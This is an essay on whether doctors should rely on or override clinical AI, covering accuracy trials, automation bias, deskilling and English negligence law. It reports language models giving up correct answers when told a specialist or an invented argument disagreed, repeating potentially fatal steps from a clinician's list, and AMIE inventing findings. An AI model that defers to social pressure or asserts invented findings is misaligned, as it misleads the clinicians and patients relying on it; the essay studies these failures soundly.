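The best-known failure of this kind is a sepsis prediction model that the American company Epic built into its hospital records software. According to Sánchez, independent researchers tested the model on hospital patients and found an AUC of only 0.63. This means that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Hospitals were already using the model, and Sánchez adds that routine use hadn't revealed the problem.

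More advanced models haven't solved the problem. Berz cites studies in which hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and newer kinds of neural network also did much worse under stress testing. She blames training on old patient records, which leaves models poorly prepared for unusual cases such as patients with abnormal vital signs, for whom a warning often matters most.

A system's accuracy can also change when its maker updates it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography system, the older of which was used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the newer version did so in 44.5% of cases and the older one in 45.0%. The update therefore made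 the system better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at flagging those they had missed. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer language models to do better than GPT-4o, but a hospital that installs one can't assume that it has the older model's safety record.

### Patients the studies leave out

Even a large trial can provide little evidence about some of the patients a doctor sees. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients analysed in the Penda trial were over 55. The Boston study of AMIE excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who could only use a phone. Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models are trained mostly on records from rich countries, so they may be wrong about which diseases are likely elsewhere and which treatments a clinic can provide.

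Good overall results can hide harm to a minority, as Berz points out, and separate figures for each group reveal it only if the group is large enough. Suppose a test of a skin-cancer system includes 200 melanomas, 6 of them on dark skin, and the system finds all 6. A system that misses 40% of melanomas on dark skin would still find all 6 about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the system misses no more than 5%, researchers would need a test with about 60 such melanomas, and the system would have to find every one.

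In MASAI, sensitivity rose consistently across ages and breast densities, which is a good reason to apply the result to most women like those in the trial. However, it rose only for invasive cancers, not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

A system that performs poorly on some group of patients may still be more accurate than the doctor. If a doctor has seen few melanomas on dark skin and misses half of them, a system that misses 40% is an improvement. When neither has a track record with similar patients, there is no basis for a duty to rely on the system, and the doctor has more reason to order a biopsy or ask someone with the right experience.

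### The average doctor and this one

If a system outperforms 61% of radiologists, the other 39% are at least as accurate as it is. In the Max Planck study, about 15% of doctors did at least as well as the AI collectives. A doctor who is at least as accurate as the system has no accuracy-based duty to follow it, though she may still do better by combining its result with her own judgment.

A clinician probably can't tell whether she is in the minority who are more accurate than the AI system. Suppose she gets 85 of 100 test cases right, and the system is known to be right 88% of the time. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. She would need roughly 1,000 cases to distinguish 85% from 88% with any confidence. A radiologist in a screening programme might collect that many results, provided she counted cancers and healthy women separately, but a GP never will for any one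 disease. Without such a record, she should assume that the system is probably more accurate than she is.

Whether a clinician has reason to defer to AI also depends on her training. Penda's tool advised clinical officers. AMIE helped general cardiologists, and specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the cardiologists' work. Neither study tested whether AI helps those specialists, so neither gives them a reason to defer to it.

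The cardiology trial also produced something like a real broken-leg case. Two scans gave different figures for how strongly a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one of them must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had been treated between the scans. The cardiologists could see this from the chart, but AMIE had no access to the dates. AMIE also sometimes invented findings, and in 6.5% of cases the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. When one of them asked about a heart abnormality that AMIE had described but that wasn't in the imaging report, AMIE withdrew the claim.

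Despite these mistakes, cardiologists who used AMIE made fewer serious errors than those who didn't, which was the trial's main result. But they were free to check its claims against the chart. The trial therefore supports using AMIE when clinicians can check it, and doesn't show what would have happened had they accepted everything it wrote.

### Where superiority is established

The strongest evidence is for narrow tasks that involve looking for something visible. Radiologists supported by AI find more breast cancers than two radiologists working without it, without raising more false alarms, and doctors using AI during colonoscopy find more adenomas. It is still uncertain whether AI alone is better than a good radiologist, because its lead largely disappeared when researchers compared it with readings radiologists made during their normal work.

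There is good evidence of a different sort for AI screening for diabetic retinopathy. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system correctly identified 87.2% of those with retinopathy and 90.7% of those without it. The system met targets set in advance, which shows that it is accurate enough to use but not that it is more accurate than an eye specialist. That may be enough for a patient who would otherwise wait months to see a specialist.

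Sánchez concludes that AI hasn't been shown to improve doctors' performance in open-ended diagnosis, and he counts only one randomised trial, which used written cases. That is slightly too pessimistic, because the cardiology trial also required open-ended judgement and AI helped there. Together, the cardiology trial and the emergency study make a good case for asking a language model for a second opinion, particularly early on, when little is known about the patient. They don't establish that the model diagnoses better than the doctor who has examined the patient.

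The evidence is weakest for choosing treatment. The Boston clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and the Penda trial found no clear improvement in patients' health. In a more informative trial, clinicians would record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Researchers would then follow the patients for whom the two decisions differed until they could tell which was right.

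## Whether clinicians can tell when to follow and when to override

A doctor over-relies on an AI system when she accepts wrong advice and makes an error she would otherwise have avoided. She under-relies on it when she rejects correct advice and keeps her own wrong answer. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias. Her trust is calibrated if she relies on the system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Clinician discretion and mandatory sign-off both depend on calibrated trust.

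### Putting a number on calibrated trust

Take again the system that is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor who is right in 80, with independent errors. Both are right in 72 cases, only the system in 18 and only the doctor in 8. Assume she keeps her answer whenever the system agrees. Let *x* be the share of the 18 cases in which she accepts the system's correct advice, and *y* the share of the 8 cases in which she rejects its wrong advice. Together they then get 72 + 18*x* + 8*y* cases right.

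| How she uses the advice | *x* | *y* | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 50% | 50% | 85 |
| Is slightly better than a coin | 60% | 60% | 87.6 |
| Always follows the system | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Discriminates fairly well | 80% | 70% | 92 |
| Accepts most advice, resists half the errors | 90% | 50% | 92.2 |

A doctor who is slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad gets more cases right than the 80 she would get alone, but fewer than the system would get alone. To beat the system, she has to correct more of its errors than she introduces by rejecting its correct advice. This means 8*y* must be larger than 18(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of correct advice she accepts and *y* is the share of wrong advice she resists. If she resists 70% of the wrong advice, she must accept more than 69% of the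 correct advice.

Neither share means much without the other. A doctor who accepts 90% of all advice without reading it follows 90% of the right advice (*x*) but overrides only 10% of the wrong advice (*y*). The two shares add up to 100% for anyone who accepts advice without regard to whether it is right. A total above 100% shows some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Hospitals usually know how often clinicians override a system, but not how often they are right to override or follow it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper also describes a hypothetical nurse practitioner who rejects a sound recommendation for a heart drug because he has never started a patient on it, and a colleague who accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit. Neither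 his override nor her acceptance shows whether the advice was good. To measure how often clinicians choose correctly, researchers need to record each clinician's answer before showing them the advice, and to know which answer was right.

### Good advice left unused

The best-known early trial with a language model suggested that doctors make poor use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the others could not use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians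 without it.

Some of the physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it because they asked the wrong question. The result for the patient is the same in both cases, and the scores don't show which one happened.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials of physicians working with AI. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and either way they did better than with the usual resources. But in neither trial did physicians with AI clearly outperform the AI alone, although they should have if they were good at spotting its mistakes.

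Under-reliance is also easy to mistake for good judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting its assessments. That seems right, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored everything the chatbot wrote, including the parts that were correct.

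### Advice that is wrong on purpose

In the clearest tests of over-reliance, researchers deliberately give doctors bad advice. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

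| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had some reason to think the system was better than it was, so it would be too harsh to call this blind obedience. They had just watched it get 10 mammograms in a row right, which a system that is wrong 30% of the time would do only about once in 35 attempts. But when a suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists, who had the best chance of seeing that it didn't fit the image, were wrong more often than right.

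*AI Consilium* also summarises a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a systematically biased model. The advice made them less accurate. Adding pictures that explained the model's output didn't remove the harm.

The same problem arises with language models, which give their advice in prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

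The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points per flawed case. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

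The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A hospital would also soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time. But rare errors are harder to catch, so a tool with a lower error rate could harm fewer patients and still have a worse *y*.

Two studies of pathologists show that the harm from relying on AI depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the lung study *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists did worse with AI in 32 readings, and in 12 they adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment. Even if every wrong prediction had misled them, only about 2% of readings would have been worse.

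In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones, so on this measure the experts would have done better to ignore the AI. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but when they gave in under pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off.

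### A study that measured both shares

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closest to measuring *x* and *y* directly. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they could change their choice once they had seen the one made by CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

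The physicians accepted 64.3% of the correct advice they needed and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice. The two shares add up to 129%, and they would add up to 100% if the physicians could not tell good advice from bad, so the physicians could tell the difference, but only modestly well. The published counts imply that CORA was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had copied every answer.

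The formula shows why. Only CORA was right in 171 of the decisions, and only the physician in 48. Physicians who resisted 65% of the wrong advice would have had to accept 82% of the correct advice just to match CORA. (Their actual score was slightly below what the formula predicts, because in six cases they apparently gave up a correct answer that CORA agreed with.)

CORA's citations strongly affected what the physicians did. The table covers the decisions in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first.

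| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| CORA right | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

The physicians were right to give supported answers more weight, since CORA was more often correct when it had support. But a supporting source mostly made them more willing to agree, whether or not the answer was correct. They abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. When they disagreed with CORA and saw no support for its answer, they mostly dismissed it, even though CORA was right in two thirds of those cases.

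Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, which is hard to do. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference.

In most of these experiments, the doctor and the AI receive the same written case, so the doctor can't know about an itch or a recent treatment that the AI wasn't told about. This removes her best reason for overriding it. The results are therefore good evidence of how well doctors find mistakes in the AI's reasoning, but only weak evidence of whether they would notice when it lacks information.

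### Filtering a list of suggestions

Plans for tests and treatment are harder to score than multiple-choice answers, because a doctor can accept one suggestion and reject the next. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 imaginary patients, one physician per patient. The physicians then read recommendations from a Google language model and could revise their plans.

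The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved for 51 plans and fell for only 6. The physicians didn't accept every recommendation. One rejected a recommendation to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. They left their plans unchanged in 22% of ordinary clinic cases but only 8% of specialist cases, where they presumably had more to learn and were less able to spot a bad suggestion.

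This small study is encouraging but has several weaknesses. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Another Google model graded the plans, and Google's parent company paid for the work. The scoring also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a physician who added every suggestion would tend to do well. The low rate of harm doesn't measure how well the physicians resisted bad advice, because it also depends on how much bad advice they received.

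### Who benefits and who is misled

Less experienced doctors often gain most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians recognise rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Much of this gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased. In the mammography study, inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong.

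Junior doctors may still do best by following a system that is much more accurate than they are, but they are also the least able to catch its errors, which is a problem if a hospital relies on them to do so.

### Which remedies help

Evidence is mixed on whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors spot bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and three other groups saw GPT-4's answer in different formats.

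| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists shown the ranked list gave it as their diagnosis far more often than the others did. This is the more surprising result, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, and Spitzer and colleagues had expected that the list might keep them from settling on one too early.

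Step-by-step reasoning did better partly because the advice it came with was more often correct. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. It remains the most promising format, but CORA's citations suggest that giving reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

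A second trial with deliberate errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning physicians that the AI might be wrong improved their assessments. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other kinds of language model. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

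This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers randomly assigned the warning and the warning addresses the individual case. But other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models learned the same outdated treatment from the same textbooks, the light will be green when one of them recommends it. A red light on correct advice would also do harm by lowering *x*.

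Having a doctor record her judgment before she sees the AI's advice keeps that judgment independent and lets the hospital measure her *x* and *y*, but bad advice can still mislead her. Chanda's physicians all recorded their own answers first, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The experts who estimated tumour cells had also made an initial estimate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the AI than with the usual resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

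The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in their use. That could be because training teaches doctors to make better use of good advice, which is a different skill from recognising bad advice.

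**Selective display.** A system could show its advice only when it is confident. In the earlier example of a system that marks 20 of its 100 outputs as uncertain, this would raise the number of correct diagnoses to 93 if the doctor judged the uncertain cases as well as she would have without the system, but she may not. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led people to miss more positive cases. Perhaps they took the lack of advice as reassurance, in which case the screen should clearly show that the system can't judge this patient.

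### When the doctor changes the system's mind

Doctors also influence a language model's answers. A doctor often types in what she thinks is wrong with the patient and asks the model whether she is right. If the answer is yes, she may take it as a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight language models in 21 settings on 61 published cases. Each model first worked from the case alone, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. Although the researchers told the models to do their own analysis, the proportion of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with an expert clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

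The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so copying from it improved the models' answers. When the researchers supplied a list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini-3-Pro. The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Signalling that the clinician was unsure restored accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on.

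An AI's answer also seems to depend on who disagrees with it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, put 308 exam-style questions to three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Claude switched to a different answer in 3.5% of cases when told that a medical student had chosen it, and in 14.4% when told that a specialist had. The models were also more likely to switch when told that the physician had got the last nine cases right, although they never saw those cases. A plausible but invented argument for a wrong answer overturned about 30% of initially correct answers.

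The models' stated confidence was little help in predicting this. When the clinician offered no argument, that confidence was around 90% for both right and wrong answers.

An AI system can lose much of its value as a check on a doctor while staying almost as accurate. Suppose a doctor who is right in 800 of 1,000 cases tells the system her diagnosis and her reasons. The system switches to her diagnosis in 30% of the 180 cases where only it was right, and in 60% of the 80 cases where only she was. It loses 54 correct answers and gains 48, so its accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.4%, but it now catches 126 of her errors instead of 180.

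| Out of 1,000 cases | Doctor says nothing first | Doctor argues her view first |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 900 | 894 |
| They agree and are right | 720 | 768 |
| They agree and are wrong | 20 | 74 |
| Share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong | 1 in 37 | 1 in 11 |
| System correctly contradicts her | 180 | 126 |

A diagnosis that she and the system agree on is now more than three times as likely to be wrong, and she gets 54 fewer useful warnings. A hospital that monitored only the system's accuracy would miss both changes, because that accuracy has hardly moved.

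To avoid this, the doctor should give the system her findings, including the itch and the recent treatment, and keep her diagnosis to herself until it has answered. If she then disputes its answer and it changes to match hers, she shouldn't count the agreement as new evidence.

### Whether doctors lose the skill they need

A doctor can resist an AI system's wrong advice only if she can sometimes do better than the system, and she may get worse at this if the system does most of the work. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found disagreement about whether physicians are equipped to monitor AI at all. Several of the articles warn that physicians' skills may erode, and one compares physicians to pilots who depend too much on autopilot. Until recently, there was almost no clinical evidence on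 whether this erosion happens.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for detecting growths in the bowel. The centres then used the software on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

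Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reasons for the examinations also differed, and were unknown for more than a third of patients. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. But every centre in the study had introduced AI, so any other change at these centres that winter could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

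The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was almost identical in the two periods, and the doctors found 6 cancers before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that most of the missed growths were less dangerous.

Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have become less attentive instead. Scientific American quotes the researchers as saying that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without it. Doctors who had only become less attentive might recover quickly if someone pointed it out, without having to relearn the skill.

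A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
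|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI. Their later detection rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither group got measurably worse after using AI. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher, without adjustment for differences between patients. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, though the Polish estimate is imprecise.

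Both studies could be right. The Norwegian researchers counted only growths of 5 mm or more, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, so AI might make doctors less careful about very small ones. Also, the doctors in Norway no longer had the software, whereas a doctor in Poland working without it knew it would soon be back and might have relaxed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need to do more to confirm the effect and that nobody has an established solution.

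If the Polish result is real, it also casts some doubt on the benefits of AI in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the same doctors worked with and without AI in some of these trials, and were less careful without it, part of that gain would come from doctors doing worse in the control group.

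### Whether a duty to override can last

Even a small loss of skill can turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose the doctor who used to be right in 80 of 100 cases is now right in 70, while the system is still right in 90 and their errors are still independent. Both are now right in 63 cases, only the system in 27 and only the doctor in 7. If she still accepts 80% of the system's correct advice when she is wrong, and rejects 70% of its wrong advice when she is right, they get 89.5 cases right together, down from 92. Her review used to improve on the system's 90 and now makes the result slightly worse. She would probably also have become worse at recognising the system's mistakes.

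Improving the system has the same effect. If it is right in 98 of 100 cases and the doctor is still right in 80, only she is right in fewer than 2 cases, while only the system is right in almost 20. A doctor who resists 70% of its errors would have to accept more than 94% of its correct advice to improve on the system alone, and none of the physicians in these experiments came close to that.

A hospital that wants its doctors to keep overriding AI therefore has to maintain their skill deliberately. Lange suggests that weighing AI advice against one's own evidence preserves skill, but none of these studies tested this. Setting aside days without AI may not be enough, since nearly half of the Polish colonoscopies after the software arrived took place without it. Patients seen on those days would also miss whatever benefit the software offers.

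Practice on stored cases avoids that problem. A hospital could regularly give its radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, some accompanied by wrong advice, and work out each radiologist's *x* and *y*. Those who reliably outperform the system could keep a general power to overrule its readings. For the others, a general duty to override would make care worse, so the hospital should narrow it to problems they can spot without reading scans better than the system does. A radiologist whose skill at reading scans has declined can still notice that the scan belongs to a different patient, or that the shadow the system has flagged is where a surgeon operated last month.

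## When negligence law requires or excuses reliance

A hospital can work out which of its radiologists read scans better than its AI system does. But a court deciding a patient's negligence claim will focus less on who was more accurate than on whether the radiologist acted reasonably. A mistake alone does not make her negligent, and she can be negligent even if she followed a system with a better record than her own.

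In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on liability for harm from AI. The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that very few cases had reached the courts by then. The taskforce's statement doesn't bind judges, though the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them. For now, lawyers mostly argue about how far judges will extend older cases that didn't involve AI.

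### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

A patient who sues for negligence in England has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The test for the standard of care comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after staff gave him no relaxant drugs and didn't hold him down. He lost because acceptable practice varied at the time. Under *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if many other doctors would have done something else.

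On its own, that test would let a profession protect outdated habits. *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, which means the experts who defend it must have weighed its risks and benefits. In *Bolitho*, a child died after nobody intubated him, but the doctors still won because the court thought it reasonable not to intubate.

A dermatologist who reads lesions without AI can easily find respectable colleagues who do the same, so *Bolam* protects her today, but under *Bolitho* that protection might not last. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours. She could face criticism, especially if her reasons for not using it are illogical. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for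 failing to use AI* reports that a court would ask whether a reasonable colleague of similar seniority or specialism ought to have used AI in the same situation. Specialism matters because evidence that AI helps general cardiologists may not count against a specialist in inherited heart disease.

The same two tests apply when a doctor has seen an AI system's output and rejected it. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999) as a case in which even a small likelihood of serious harm made it illogical not to refer a patient. Similarly, if a flagged lesion has a one-in-four chance of being melanoma, a GP may be right that it is probably harmless and still have no logical defence for skipping the biopsy.

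### Berz's conditions for a duty

Berz asks when a court should treat a failure to use or follow AI as a possible breach. She argues that a system's better statistics alone are never enough. Doctors usually can't tell from published figures how likely the system is to be wrong about a particular patient, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question. Courts have also long been reluctant to decide an individual's case using figures about a population. In her view, it matters whether the clinician "had reason to trust" the system, and an accuracy score alone doesn't provide that reason.

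Berz thinks a duty to *use* a system can arise only if three conditions hold:

1. A regulator has approved it for this purpose.
2. A body such as NICE or a Royal College has endorsed it, after considering its effectiveness and cost as well as its safety.
3. Its users can find out beforehand what it is for, what data its developers used and where its performance falls short.

A doctor has a duty to engage with a particular output, and perhaps to follow it, only if two more conditions are met. The system must be suitable for this patient, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced this result. Berz would accept a heat map or a list of the features that contributed most to the estimate, and doesn't ask for a full account of the calculation.

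Once the conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use the system has to explain why. She might say that it was out of order, that the patient refused it, or that the patient was unlike those it was designed for. Feeling uneasy about it isn't enough. If she uses the system but rejects its advice, she needs a clinical reason, though departing from the advice isn't automatically negligent. Courts already treat NICE guidelines in much the same way.

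Berz sometimes describes a duty to "engage with" the output and sometimes a duty to "follow" it. The duty to engage is much easier to defend. A doctor who reads a recommendation carefully, checks it against the patient's history and rejects it for a stated reason has done what a reasonable colleague would do, even if she turns out to be wrong.

The endorsement condition leaves doctors free to ignore a good AI system until an institution endorses it, which could take years. NICE took nine months to move from its draft on DERM to a conditional recommendation. Berz allows that a duty could also arise from ordinary practice once most of the profession relies on a system, but she has good reason to look to institutions first. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI system, 20 of them legally necessary, and no dermatologist can complete those while also seeing patients. It makes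 little sense to blame a dermatologist for not using a system the hospital hasn't bought.

Endorsement also helps a clinician who follows bad advice. Berz imagines one who misses a brain tumour because an AI system found no sign of it and she didn't investigate further. If NICE had recommended the system, she would start with a strong defence. She would lose it if she had used the system on a kind of patient it hadn't been tested on, or had ignored symptoms or laboratory results that suggested a tumour.

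### Ignoring an accurate system that nobody can explain

The interpretability condition is the most doubtful part of this framework. Suppose NICE endorses a black-box system that reads chest X-rays, and studies in NHS hospitals have found that when it flags a scan that a radiologist has cleared, the patient has cancer 30% of the time. The system flags a man's scan without explanation. The radiologist sees nothing wrong and sends him home without a further test, and he later dies of lung cancer.

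An output can create a duty even if it is not interpretable. Otherwise the radiologist would have been free to ignore this one, even though she knew, or should have known, that the patient had a 30% chance of cancer. The lack of an explanation did not lower that risk, and a CT scan would probably have shown whether he had the disease. She might find colleagues who would also have sent him home, but under *Bolitho* they would need a better reason than not knowing what the system had detected.

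Berz argues that a doctor who relies on AI may have a duty to investigate further if the consequences are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output. She seems to have in mind a doctor who is inclined to accept the output, but it would be odd if the same lack of a reason obliged that doctor to order a scan and excused a sceptical doctor from ordering one. If her principle applies to both, the radiologist would have to check the alarm but would not have to believe it.

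The argument that interpretability matters is stronger when the system recommends a treatment, because the doctor then has to discuss it with the patient and can't simply order a test to check the recommendation. Even then, a heat map is a poor basis for a legal duty, because explanations produced after the fact can misrepresent what drove the output. A doctor might acquire a duty to follow advice because of a false explanation.

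### Proving what the system would have shown

A patient who proves that his doctor should have used AI can still lose, because he must also show that it would probably have made a difference. Suppose a radiologist finds 85 of 100 tumours and an AI system finds 88. The system finds 82 of the 85 that she finds, but only 6 of the 15 that she misses. Although the system finds more tumours overall, there is only a 40% chance that it would have caught a tumour she missed, so on those figures alone the patient's claim fails.

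He may not have to depend on those figures. Mandagere reports that the taskforce suggested experts could sometimes fill a gap in the evidence by experiment. If the hospital has kept the scan, an expert could run it through the system and see whether it flags the tumour. The result would be far more persuasive than the 40%, provided the expert could get the version in use at the time. This would be much harder with a chatbot, because nobody can be sure what the doctor would have typed.

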